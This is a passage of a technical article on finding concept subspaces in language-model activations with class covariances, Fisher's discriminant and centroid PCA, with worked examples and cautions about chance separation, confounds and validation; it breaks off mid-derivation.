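# Finding concept subspaces in neural activations with class covariances and Fisher's discriminant, and testing them with permutation and cross-validation

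## What a concept subspace is and how covariance splits by class

A concept subspace is a small set of directions in the much larger space of a neural network's internal activity. Researchers claim that these directions carry one human-interpretable property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, the truth of a statement or the last digit of a product. One way to look for them, which is older than neural networks, is to sort examples by label and compare how far apart the group averages are with how widely the examples scatter within each group. This requires little more than means and covariances, but with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, it can find convincing subspaces in pure noise.

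### Activations and labelled concepts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it computes a vector of d numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. To predict the next word, the model takes the inner product of the final vector with a stored vector for every word in the vocabulary, then exponentiates and normalises the results into probabilities (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*). The next word therefore depends on the preceding text only through the d numbers in that final vector.

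For example, in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave two-digit additions and multiplications to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have d = 4,096. They recorded activations at five layers of each model, at the final "=" sign just before the answer. Each prompt, such as "23 × 17 =", therefore gives one point in a 4,096-dimensional space per layer.

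A concept is a labelled variable with K classes. Since 23 × 17 = 391, this activation has the label 1 for the concept "units digit of the answer", which has K = 10 classes. Its label for "units digit of the first number" is 3, and its label for "units carry" is 2 because 3 × 7 = 21. Kumar and colleagues listed 108 such concepts over the two tasks. Many of them constrain one another, which matters when deciding which concept a direction belongs to.

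Researchers do not agree on what counts as a concept. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, so anything one can label qualifies. Park and colleagues require a concept to be a factor that can vary on its own, as when a text changes from English to French without its subject changing from men to women. Covariance methods identify a concept only by its labels, so they use the looser definition and can confuse a concept with another that is correlated with it. For example, if the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, a probe (a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations) can use the male direction to predict French, and its accuracy on similar texts will not reveal this.

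### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that a concept occupies only a few directions out of 4,096. Park and colleagues separate three claims made under that name. The first is that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie in a common subspace. The second is that a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the d numbers, can read off the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector to an activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, finds that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts. In one of its examples, a linear probe could read the board position from a board-game model once researchers labeled the pieces as "one's own" and "the opponent's". Whether a concept looks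 linear can therefore depend on how researchers label it.

The best-known exceptions are rings. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that in the model Mistral 7B, the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, an arrangement that no single direction captures. It also found that phrases placing an event very early or very late on a given day shift the activation towards the neighbouring day, as one would expect if the ring were continuous. Researchers disagree about what the rings mean. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) interprets the weekday ring as seven discrete states with nothing meaningful between them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that similar circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, and notes that the field has no agreed formulation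 of the hypothesis.

This disagreement matters less for a covariance method than it might seem. A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace, so comparing class averages can find the plane, though it will not identify the shape inside. The method fails when a concept's classes share the same average. For example, if the activations of one class formed a ring around those of another, with the same centre, the averages would coincide and the method would find nothing, even if a curved boundary could easily separate the two classes.

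### Variance, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector w of length one. The projection wᵀx measures how far activation x extends along w, and the variance of wᵀx over all examples is the variance along w. For every direction, this variance equals wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Σ is d × d, and its entry (i, j) is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. The class mean μ_k is the average activation of the examples with label k.

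A subspace consists of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors. If r perpendicular vectors of length one form the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ projects each activation x to the nearest point in the subspace they span, leaving the remainder (I − P)x. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses this projection to split activation space into a concept subspace, with K − 1 dimensions for K classes, and everything perpendicular to it. In general, a projection is any matrix with P² = P, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. This definition also includes oblique projections, which move points into the subspace along directions that aren't perpendicular to it.

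Under Naowarat and colleagues' definition, any subspace may count as a concept subspace for any concept, so the claim that a particular subspace carries the concept needs separate evidence.

"Nearest" and "perpendicular" depend on how we measure distances and angles. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying a model's final context vectors by any invertible matrix, and making the compensating change to its stored word vectors, leaves every output probability unchanged. Training on those probabilities therefore gives no reason to prefer ordinary lengths and angles. A ratio of two variances of the same number wᵀx avoids this problem because any rescaling multiplies both variances by the same factor.

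### The law of total covariance

The ratio in question comes from an exact identity. Write x for an activation and y for its label. Then

Cov(x) = Cov(E[x|y]) + E[Cov(x|y)].

The first term on the right is the between-class covariance, Σ_B, which is the covariance of the activations after each one is replaced by its class mean. The second is the within-class covariance, Σ_W, which is the covariance of each class around its own mean, averaged over classes. To see why the two add up to the total, let μ be the overall mean, so that x − μ = (μ_y − μ) + (x − μ_y). Multiplying this sum by its own transpose and averaging gives the two terms plus cross products, which average to zero because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class.

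Six points with d = 2 are enough to check this. Let class A contain (1, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 4), with mean (3, 2), and let class B contain (2, 5), (5, 5) and (8, 8), with mean (5, 6). The overall mean is (4, 4), so the class means relative to it are (−1, −2) and (1, 2). Averaging the squares and products of these coordinates over the two classes gives Σ_B. Class A has variances 2 and 2 and covariance 1, and class B has variances 6 and 2 and covariance 3. Averaging the two classes' covariance matrices gives Σ_W.

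| | Σ_B | Σ_W | Σ_B + Σ_W | Cov(x), from all six points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of first coordinate | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of second coordinate | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Covariance of the two | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The last column is computed without the labels. For the first coordinate, the deviations from the overall mean of 4 are −3, 0, 0, −2, 1 and 4. Their squares sum to 30, so the variance is 30/6 = 5.

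The Fisher ratio is the between-class variance divided by the within-class variance. It is 1/4 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The between-class variance reaches its maximum of 5 along the line joining the two class means, but the within-class variance there is 4, so the ratio is only 1.25 and this direction separates the classes less well than the second coordinate. To find the direction with the highest Fisher ratio, we solve the generalised eigenproblem Σ_B w = λ Σ_W w.

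The identity holds exactly in a sample only if one divides by n throughout (not n − 1) and weights each class by its share of the examples. Kumar and colleagues use these weights to limit the influence of digit values with few problems. Others weight every class equally, which changes both matrices when the classes are unbalanced.

Σ_B also has rank at most K − 1, because the weighted deviations of the K class means from the overall mean sum to zero. It therefore spans at most one dimension for two classes, and at most nine out of 4,096 for ten digits. Σ_W can have rank up to d and is much harder to estimate. Kumar and colleagues dropped any concept value with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems because smaller groups gave unstable covariances.

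The phrase "conditional covariance" can refer to either term of the identity. In probability theory, Cov(x|y = k) is the covariance inside one class. But Da Veiga, Loubes and Solís (2011), in *Efficient estimation of conditional covariance matrices for dimension reduction*, use the phrase for Cov(E[X|Y]), the between-class term. They work on sliced inverse regression, which takes the leading eigenvectors of that matrix to look for informative directions when the label is continuous. *Kernel dimension reduction in regression* (2009) relates its conditional covariance operator to the expected conditional variance, the within-class term.

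The same work also restates a regression formula for the covariance left in the activations x after the best linear prediction from another variable z, such as prompt length: Σ_xx − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ Σ_zx. People describe this as the covariance "with z held fixed". If z is the class label, coded as K − 1 indicator columns, the best linear prediction is the class mean and the formula gives Σ_W exactly. If z is numeric and its effect on the activations is nonlinear, the linear prediction misses part of that effect, which stays in the residual covariance. Papers may compute "conditional covariances" with different formulas, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing results.

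### From Fisher's irises to language models

The ratio goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) used the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that would make the difference between species means largest relative to the standard deviation within species.

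Fisher's solution covered two groups, as Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*. To include the third species, Fisher relied on a genetic hypothesis that the average *versicolor* lies between the other two species and is twice as far from *setosa* as from *virginica*. Petal length comes close to this, with means of 1.46, 4.26 and 5.55 cm for *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*. The extension to several classes is usually attributed to C. R. Rao, Fisher's doctoral student, who published it in 1948. Mardia, however, finds an incomplete attempt in Fisher's 1938 paper and its completion in his 1939 and 1940 papers, and credits the practical eigenvector solution to Bryan in 1951. Statisticians call the resulting directions canonical variates. The first canonical variate alone misclassifies two of the 150 irises, but it was computed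 from those same flowers.

Neuroscientists later applied the same analysis to firing rates instead of petal measurements. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) writes out the between-class and within-class covariances for recordings from many neurons, treating each task condition as a class. It argues, however, that Fisher's method is less suitable than its own technique for separating several task variables in such data.

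The method now has several uses in language models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applies it to the vectors that represent numbers in models, and proves that two sets of vectors can have identical Fourier spectra, and so look equally periodic, yet differ greatly in how well a linear probe separates the classes. This difference in separability comes from Σ_W. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) computes Fisher directions in two Qwen models and a Llama model to steer their output, using shrinkage, which pulls the estimated Σ_W towards a simpler matrix. It also tries a related method that compares the covariance of one target's examples with that of the other targets' examples, so neither matrix is Σ_B. Kumar and colleagues build their subspace from the class means alone and run Fisher's analysis inside it only as a check.

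Fisher had four measurements on each of 150 flowers, whereas a study of activations may have 4,096 measurements on each of only 30 examples of a class. This difference in scale determines the order of the work. The analyst first chooses examples so that the label does not vary with topic or prompt length, then estimates the two covariances and the directions. The next step is to score the directions on examples not used for fitting, because in so many dimensions some direction will separate the fitted examples under almost any labelling. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels shows how high a score chance alone can produce, and resampling gives intervals for the result and for the number of dimensions it supports. The analyst interprets the directions last, because a direction can pass all these checks and still represent a related concept or something the model does not use.

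## Choosing examples and measuring how class means differ

Σ_B depends only on the class means, so it reflects anything that shifts them, including features that merely accompany the concept. The analyst can avoid much of their effect by choosing examples well. But even well-chosen classes have sample means that differ by chance, and in 4,096 dimensions the chance difference is large.

### Layer, token position and sampling unit

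A model with 32 layers that reads a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, and the class means will differ somewhat at all of them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common practice of computing a separate difference for each layer and token position, then picking one by hand or with a numerical criterion. Picking the best of 1,600 candidates is a form of fitting, because the chosen one will tend to look better than it is. Fixing the layer and position in advance is safer, as is choosing them on examples not used for the final score.

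A concept may also have no single best layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts through the layers of 35 models and found that the separation between classes often has several peaks. (Henry, an independent researcher, retracted some of the paper's claims in its second version but kept this one.) Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took most of their results from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, after finding that the emotions keep roughly the same arrangement from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

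*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) uses activations at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has attended to all of it. Sofroniew and colleagues worked with short stories and averaged activations over every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. With either choice, the position must play the same role in every class. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a small shift in position in GLM-Z1-9B, whose prompt template ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. Between the token just before the marker and the last token after it, the activation changed by 86.5% of its length on average. If only one class of prompts ended with such a marker, the marker could dominate the difference between class means.

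The analyst also has to decide what counts as one example, because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent observations. If u questions supply m activations each, and activations from the same question have correlation ρ, the um activations are equivalent to um/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 questions, ten paraphrases of each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 activations are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

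Sometimes the sampling unit is the class itself, as when each class is a speaker and the claim is about speakers in general. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace in the speech model HuBERT from five hours of recordings, which contain many activations but only 40 speakers. A probe for telling 40 other speakers apart reached 48.9% accuracy inside the subspace and 79.9% with all the dimensions. Estimating a subspace of the same size from 1,172 speakers raised the accuracy inside the subspace to 60.9%.

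Class balance affects precision too. The sampling variance of the difference between two class means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes. Splitting 200 examples 180 to 20 gives a variance 2.8 times as large as an even split.

### Variables that move with the label

Suppose we want to find a direction for truth, and we collect 100 true and 100 false statements about cities and chemistry. Suppose also that the first coordinate of the activation depends only on topic and the second only on truth, and that most of the true statements are about cities.

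| Topic | Mean of true statements | Mean of false statements | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (10, 1), from 80 | (10, 0), from 20 | (0, 1) |
| Chemistry | (0, 1), from 20 | (0, 0), from 80 | (0, 1) |
| Both | (8, 1), from 100 | (2, 0), from 100 | (6, 1) |

Within each topic, the difference between class means is (0, 1), which reflects only truth. Over all statements it is (6, 1), and topic accounts for 36 of the 37 units of squared length. Collecting more statements in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of topic.

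Devbunova (2026) found something similar in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which studies whether models internally distinguish tests from real use. Researchers often train probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a rigid layout. Devbunova first removed the difference in length (medians of 248 and 113 characters) by sorting prompts into 30 length bins and drawing equal numbers from each, which left 1,076 prompts per class. A probe trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B then seemed to work almost perfectly. However, when Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test item written as conversation.

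Training a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%, and this probe labelled all the conversational test items as tests. This supports crossing the nuisance variable with the label, but it doesn't establish that the second probe detects purpose. The four combinations come from different datasets or from a rewriting model, and the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so the probe may have learned to distinguish the sources. Rewriting also introduced another nuisance variable, because the rewriting model sometimes filled in answers. Until Devbunova removed them, the first probe labelled only 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as tests.

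Length is worth checking in any text dataset. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines an apparent difference in how similar comments had become within two political groups on Reddit. Replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, which discards topic, ideology, date and author, still reproduced 81% of the difference. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar control for studies of how worked examples in a prompt change the activations. It suggests replacing the examples with random text of the same length and attributing to content only the change that the random text does not reproduce.

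### Estimators that use only the class means

For two classes, the simplest estimator is the difference in means, v = m₁ − m₂, where m_k is the average activation of class k in the sample. If the examples come in matched pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. For cases where no matched counterexamples exist, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute: subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the class. If the class makes up a share p of the data, this gives (1 − p)v, a shorter vector in the same direction.

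A linear predictor has little to use unless the class means differ. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if all the classes have the same mean, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its class mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every example, so it did no better than a constant before the replacement. This result concerns only expected loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank members of one class above members of the other more often than not.

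For more than two classes, centroid PCA subtracts the average of the K class means from each mean and takes the principal components of the result. These are the perpendicular directions along which the means vary most. Yuan and Su applied it to 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens. They wrote three instances of each concept in six forms, including English prose, Python code and mathematical notation, and averaged each concept's 18 activations so that the effect of form would largely cancel. They kept ten components. Sofroniew and colleagues applied centroid PCA to their 171 emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

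The third estimator is the covariance between activations and labels. One codes each label as K numbers, with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot label), and computes the d × K matrix of covariances. If π_k is the share of examples in class k, the average of x times the kth label is π_k μ_k, and the product of their averages is π_k μ. Column k is therefore

π_k(μ_k − μ).

These columns sum to zero, so the matrix, like Σ_B, has rank at most K − 1. The centred class means also span at most K − 1 dimensions. Without centring, the K class means can span K dimensions, but the extra dimension only reflects the overall position of the data.

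Centroid PCA, the activation–label covariance and the eigenvectors of Σ_B all span the same subspace if one keeps all the available dimensions. If one keeps fewer, the subspaces can differ because the methods weight classes differently. When one class has a tenth as many examples as another, centroid PCA weights the two equally, Σ_B gives the smaller class a tenth of the weight, and the principal directions of the activation–label covariance give it a hundredth. In Naowarat and colleagues' experiments, centroid PCA and the covariance estimator performed almost identically. Probes in each subspace identified 76.6% of speech sounds, and they identified 18.1% and 18.0% of speakers, respectively. Fisher's discriminant divides by the scatter within classes, which none of these estimators accounts for.

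### Holding a nuisance variable fixed

One can remove the effect of topic by treating each topic as a stratum and subtracting the stratum's mean from each of its activations before averaging by class. In the invented table, the mean of the city statements is (10, 0.8) and the mean of the chemistry statements is (0, 0.2). After subtraction, the true statements average (0, 0.32) and the false ones (0, −0.32), so their difference is (0, 0.64).

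The topic difference is gone and the direction is right, but the remaining difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.64. This happens because 80% of the statements about cities are true, so their mean is shifted toward the true class, and subtracting it removes part of the difference. Subtracting the unweighted average of each stratum's class means instead, here (10, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), gives a difference of (0, 1). The shrinkage rarely matters with two classes, since it changes only the length, but with more classes it can change which principal component comes first. A stratum that contains only one class should be left out because it allows no comparison between classes.

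Both versions assume that the concept shifts activations in the same way in every stratum. If truth raised a coordinate for cities and lowered it for chemistry, the effects could cancel in the average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes between removing a concept by making class means equal overall and removing it by making them equal within each stratum.

It is better to balance the strata from the start. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions. Every emotion therefore has the same mix of topics, and subtracting topic means would leave the differences between emotions unchanged. Other variables still sometimes influenced their results. To reduce this, they computed the leading principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text, enough to explain half the variance, and removed them from the emotion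 vectors. This doesn't require identifying the nuisance variables, but it also removes any part of an emotion vector that lies along those components. They report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

### Language means and differences within each problem

Punglia and colleagues compared class means by taking differences within strata. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English and machine translations of them into ten other languages. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token in every layer of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Language is the concept, and each problem is a stratum.

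MEAN-SVD, an existing method, averages over all problems to get one mean per language and finds the leading directions in which the means differ. With eleven languages, it can return at most ten directions. The researchers' method, DIFFPCA, subtracts from each activation the mean of that problem's eleven versions, scales the remainder to length one, and takes the principal components of all the remainders. Since every problem appears in every language, the subtraction alone does not change how the language means differ. Apart from the rescaling, DIFFPCA differs from MEAN-SVD because it analyses the remainders individually instead of averaging them by language. The remainders include effects of translation that vary from problem to problem, so DIFFPCA can return more than ten directions.

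The researchers then measured how much of the change from one language to another each subspace captures. For two versions of the same problem, they computed the share of the squared length of the activation difference that lies inside the subspace, and averaged it over all 55 pairs of languages. On 250 problems from another dataset, at the middle layers where capture was lowest, ten MEAN-SVD directions captured 24.0% to 44.8%, depending on the model, and ten DIFFPCA directions captured 29.6% to 46.2%. Adding directions increased the share captured. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on held-out problems from the original dataset, DIFFPCA captured 47.9% with ten directions and 74.0% with 100, whereas 100 random directions captured 2.8%.

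However, random directions are a weak comparison. Ten principal components computed without language labels did better than MEAN-SVD in two of the four models, R1-Distill-7B (26.5% against 24.0%) and GLM-Z1-9B (34.6% against 32.8%). DIFFPCA did better than these components in all four. Much of the change in activations under translation therefore lies along directions in which they vary a lot anyway, so a subspace can have a high capture score without being specific to language.

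*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison for sentiment and political leaning. It fits 20 directions to sentences that express the concept and 20 to an equal number of neutral sentences about the same topics, leaving out one topic each time. In all 40 combinations of model, concept, layer and token averaging, the concept directions captured more of the contrast on the omitted topic than the neutral directions did, so neutral variation among the same topics is not enough to explain the result.

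Punglia and colleagues also removed each subspace from the activations for the 250 problems and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. By the theorem in *LEACE*, they could not have done this if the language means for these problems differed only inside the removed subspace. So although ten directions contain every difference between the eleven language means in the data used to fit them, they miss some of the differences in these 250 problems.

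Changing the subspace while Qwen2.5-7B generated answers had mixed effects. The version that raised accuracy most, from 62.8% to 65.8%, also reduced the share of answers in the question's language from 99.8% to 80.6%. When only correct answers in the question's language counted, the best version used one direction and raised the score from 62.6% to 64.2%. The researchers chose that version on the same problems used to evaluate it, so the gain needs confirmation.

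### How far apart chance puts the class means

A sample mean is m_k = μ_k + e_k, where the error e_k averages zero over repeated samples and has covariance Σ_W/n_k if the examples are independent and the classes share the same covariance. The errors of two classes are independent, so the cross terms vanish and the expected squared distance between the sample means is

E‖m₁ − m₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr(Σ_W),

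where tr(Σ_W) is the sum of the within-class variances of all the coordinates. With d = 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and 20 examples per class, the last term is 2 × 4,096/20 = 409.6. Two classes with no true difference therefore have sample means about 20 units apart. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of only about 9, so practically every sample will show a large difference.

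If we project the same 40 examples onto the line through their two means, the classes will also look well separated, with averages 20 units apart and a standard deviation of about 1 within each class. The ratio of that gap to the standard deviation is the discriminability index, d′. Braun (2026) uses d′ in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* to predict which behaviours a vector can steer, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) computes it at every layer. Both papers compute d′ from the same activations that produced the vector, so part of its value is due to chance.

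The amount of d′ that comes from chance depends on how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. With n_k examples in each class, chance alone gives a d′ of roughly √(2D/n_k), where D = (tr Σ_W)²/tr(Σ_W²) is the effective number of dimensions. For 250 independent examples per class, this is 5.7 if all 4,096 coordinates are independent with equal variance, but only 0.9 if D is 100. D can vary between layers, so differences in d′ between layers can partly reflect differences in D.

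Even when the class means really differ, their estimated difference can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the true means are 5 units apart in the 4,096-dimensional example. The best direction would classify 99.4% of examples correctly, but with 20 examples per class, the estimated difference has a cosine of only about 0.24 with the true one. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 1,400 examples per class.

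Difference vectors from real activations can be much more stable than this. Braun computed them for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Each subset was part of the reference, so even pure noise would give a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with 150 pairs. Allowing for this overlap, a measured 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93 with the true difference, so these vectors were fairly stable, though a stable vector can still represent a nuisance variable.

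With K classes, the same errors inflate the estimated between-class covariance S_B. If n is the total number of examples and each class is weighted by its share of them,

E[S_B] = Σ_B + ((K − 1)/n) Σ_W.

Even when the factor (K − 1)/n is small, it can add a lot of variance in each direction, because S_B spans only K − 1 directions. If each of the d coordinates has within-class variance 1, the extra variance averages d/n in each of these directions. For ten digits with 30 examples each and d = 4,096, that is 4,096/300 = 13.7. The bias is also proportional to Σ_W, so chance differences between class means are largest where activations vary most within classes. In a small sample, the leading components of the class means may therefore be the directions of greatest within-class variation. This bias doesn't explain why Punglia and colleagues' label-free components did so well, since with 7,500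 problems in eleven languages the factor is only 10/82,500.

One can estimate the bias from the within-class scatter and subtract it, or use a cross-validated distance that multiplies differences from separate halves of the data. Either method corrects the estimated size of the difference on average, but doesn't make its direction more accurate. Matched pairs do improve the direction. If the two members of a pair have correlation r in every coordinate, the chance part of the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − r, so pairs with r = 0.9 would reduce it from 409.6 to about 41.

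## Fisher's discriminant and the generalised eigenproblem

Fisher's discriminant uses the scatter within classes as well as the class means to find the directions with the highest Fisher ratio. The derivation is simplest with the population covariances Σ_B and Σ_W, as if we had unlimited examples.

### Maximising the Fisher ratio

The Fisher ratio along a direction w is

J(w) = wᵀΣ_B w / wᵀΣ_W w.

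Doubling w multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the length of w makes no difference. We can therefore require wᵀΣ_W w = 1 and maximise wᵀΣ_B w under that constraint. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the function to maximise is

wᵀΣ_B w − λ(wᵀΣ_W w − 1).

Its gradient is 2Σ_B w − 2λΣ_W w. Setting this to zero gives the generalised eigenproblem:

Σ_B w = λ Σ_W w.

Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives λ = (wᵀΣ_B w) / (wᵀΣ_W w) = J(w). Each solution's eigenvalue is therefore its Fisher ratio, and the best direction is the one with the largest eigenvalue. This argument doesn't require the activations to be normally distributed.

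The eigenvector w₂ with the next largest eigenvalue has the highest Fisher ratio among directions w that satisfy wᵀΣ_W w₁ = 0, so the scores w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx are uncorrelated within classes. Σ_B has rank at most K − 1, so at most K − 1 eigenvalues are above zero.

### Solving it by whitening

Whitening with Σ_W turns this into an ordinary eigenproblem. Let z = Σ_W^(−1/2) x. In these coordinates, the within-class covariance is the identity, so examples scatter equally in every direction, and the between-class covariance is

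M = Σ_W^(−1/2) Σ_B Σ_W^(−1/2).

The denominator of the Fisher ratio now equals 1 for every unit vector u, so the best u is the leading eigenvector of M. Setting wᵀx = uᵀz gives w = Σ_W^(−1/2) u, which produces the same score from the original activation x. Fisher's method is therefore principal component analysis of the class means after whitening.

With a sample of n examples, n_k of them in class k, the procedure is as follows.

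1. Compute the mean m_k of each class and the overall mean m.
2. Subtract each activation's class mean from it, and average the products (x − m_k)(x − m_k)ᵀ over all n examples to get S_W.
3. Decompose S_W into QDQᵀ, where the columns of Q are its eigenvectors and D holds its eigenvalues, and form S_W^(−1/2) = QD^(−1/2)Qᵀ.
4. Build a K × d matrix A whose kth row is √(n_k/n) (m_k − m)ᵀ, so that AᵀA = S_B.
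5. Compute the singular value decomposition of A S_W^(−1/2). Its right singular vectors are the directions u_i, and the squares of its singular values are the Fisher ratios λ_i.
6. Convert each direction back with w_i = S_W^(−1/2) u_i, keeping at most K − 1.
7. To project onto the subspace, replace the w_i with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace (a QR decomposition does this), put them in the columns of U, and use P = UUᵀ.

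The last step is needed because the w_i are uncorrelated within classes but usually not perpendicular, so using them in place of U would not give a projection. The third step fails if S_W has no inverse, which is always true with fewer than d + K examples.

Kumar and colleagues build their subspaces from the class means alone, leaving out the whitening and decomposing A itself. They also run Fisher's analysis in the full space but do not interpret its eigenvalues, because sampling noise inflates them with only 0.7 to 2.4 problems per dimension.

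### Two classes and a worked example

Let δ be the difference between the means of two classes, and let π₁ and π₂ be the classes' shares of the examples. The class means lie at π₂δ and −π₁δ from the overall mean, so Σ_B = π₁π₂δδᵀ. For any w, the product Σ_B w = π₁π₂(δᵀw)δ points along δ or is zero. The eigenproblem therefore requires Σ_W w to point along δ, which gives

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ.

Substituting this into the Fisher ratio gives λ = π₁π₂Δ², where

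Δ² = δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ.

Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which is the length of their difference after whitening. With classes of equal size, Σ_B = δδᵀ/4 and λ = Δ²/4. With a 90:10 split, the same two distributions would give λ = 0.09Δ². Δ² is therefore better for comparing datasets with different class balances.

If Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25) and δ = (2, 0.5), the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and the second has 0.5. Dividing each entry of δ by the corresponding variance gives w = (0.5, 2), which is 62 degrees from δ. The table compares directions by their separation, (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣ_W w), which is the square of d′. The last column gives the accuracy of the best threshold if the classes are equally common and normally distributed.

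| Direction | Squared difference of means | Within-class variance | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Mean difference δ, (2, 0.5) | 18.06 | 16.06 | 1.12 | 70% |
| Fisher direction w, (0.5, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 76% |

The two coordinates are equally informative on their own. The mean difference gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second because the means are further apart there, so it separates the classes only slightly better than either coordinate alone. The Fisher direction gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first and achieves the full separation, Δ² = 2, with a Fisher ratio of λ = 0.5.

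The weights can be harder to interpret when coordinates are correlated within classes. The six points used earlier to check the law of total covariance have δ = (2, 4), within-class variances of 4 and 2, and a within-class covariance of 2. The Fisher direction is proportional to (−1, 3), and its ratio is 2.5, compared with 2 for the second coordinate alone. The first coordinate gets a negative weight even though its mean rises from class A to class B. Within each class the coordinates rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the first cancels part of the scatter in the second. A negative weight in a probe therefore does not show that the coordinate falls when the concept is present.

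A direction can also separate classes well while accounting for little of the variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) computes a Fisher direction for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the Gemma model it studies, this direction cleanly separates sycophantic responses from others but accounts for only 0.1% of the total variance. Once the direction is removed, the leading principal component of what remains accounts for 46.6%. An analyst who looked only at leading principal components could easily miss the concept. The Fisher direction's share is small compared with those components, but it is still above the average of about 0.02% per direction in a 4,096-dimensional space.

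### Reading a concept and moving with it

The vector Σ_W⁻¹δ is the best direction for reading the concept, meaning that projecting activations onto it separates the classes most. The vector δ is the direction in which the average activation moves when the concept changes. Multiplying Σ_W⁻¹δ by Σ_W gives δ.

The difference matters if we try to change the concept by adding a vector to an activation. In the worked example, adding δ to the average false activation gives the average true one. Adding (0.24, 0.94), a multiple of w, changes the score wᵀx by the same amount, so a probe based on w would not distinguish the two changes. But this second vector moves the first coordinate by 0.24 instead of 2, and the second coordinate by almost two within-class standard deviations instead of one.

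Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the reading direction turns away from δ. They imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then disturbs any score taken along the truth direction. Suppose this feature has variance v along a unit vector f, and all other variation within classes has variance σ² in every direction. Inverting Σ_W = vffᵀ + σ²I gives

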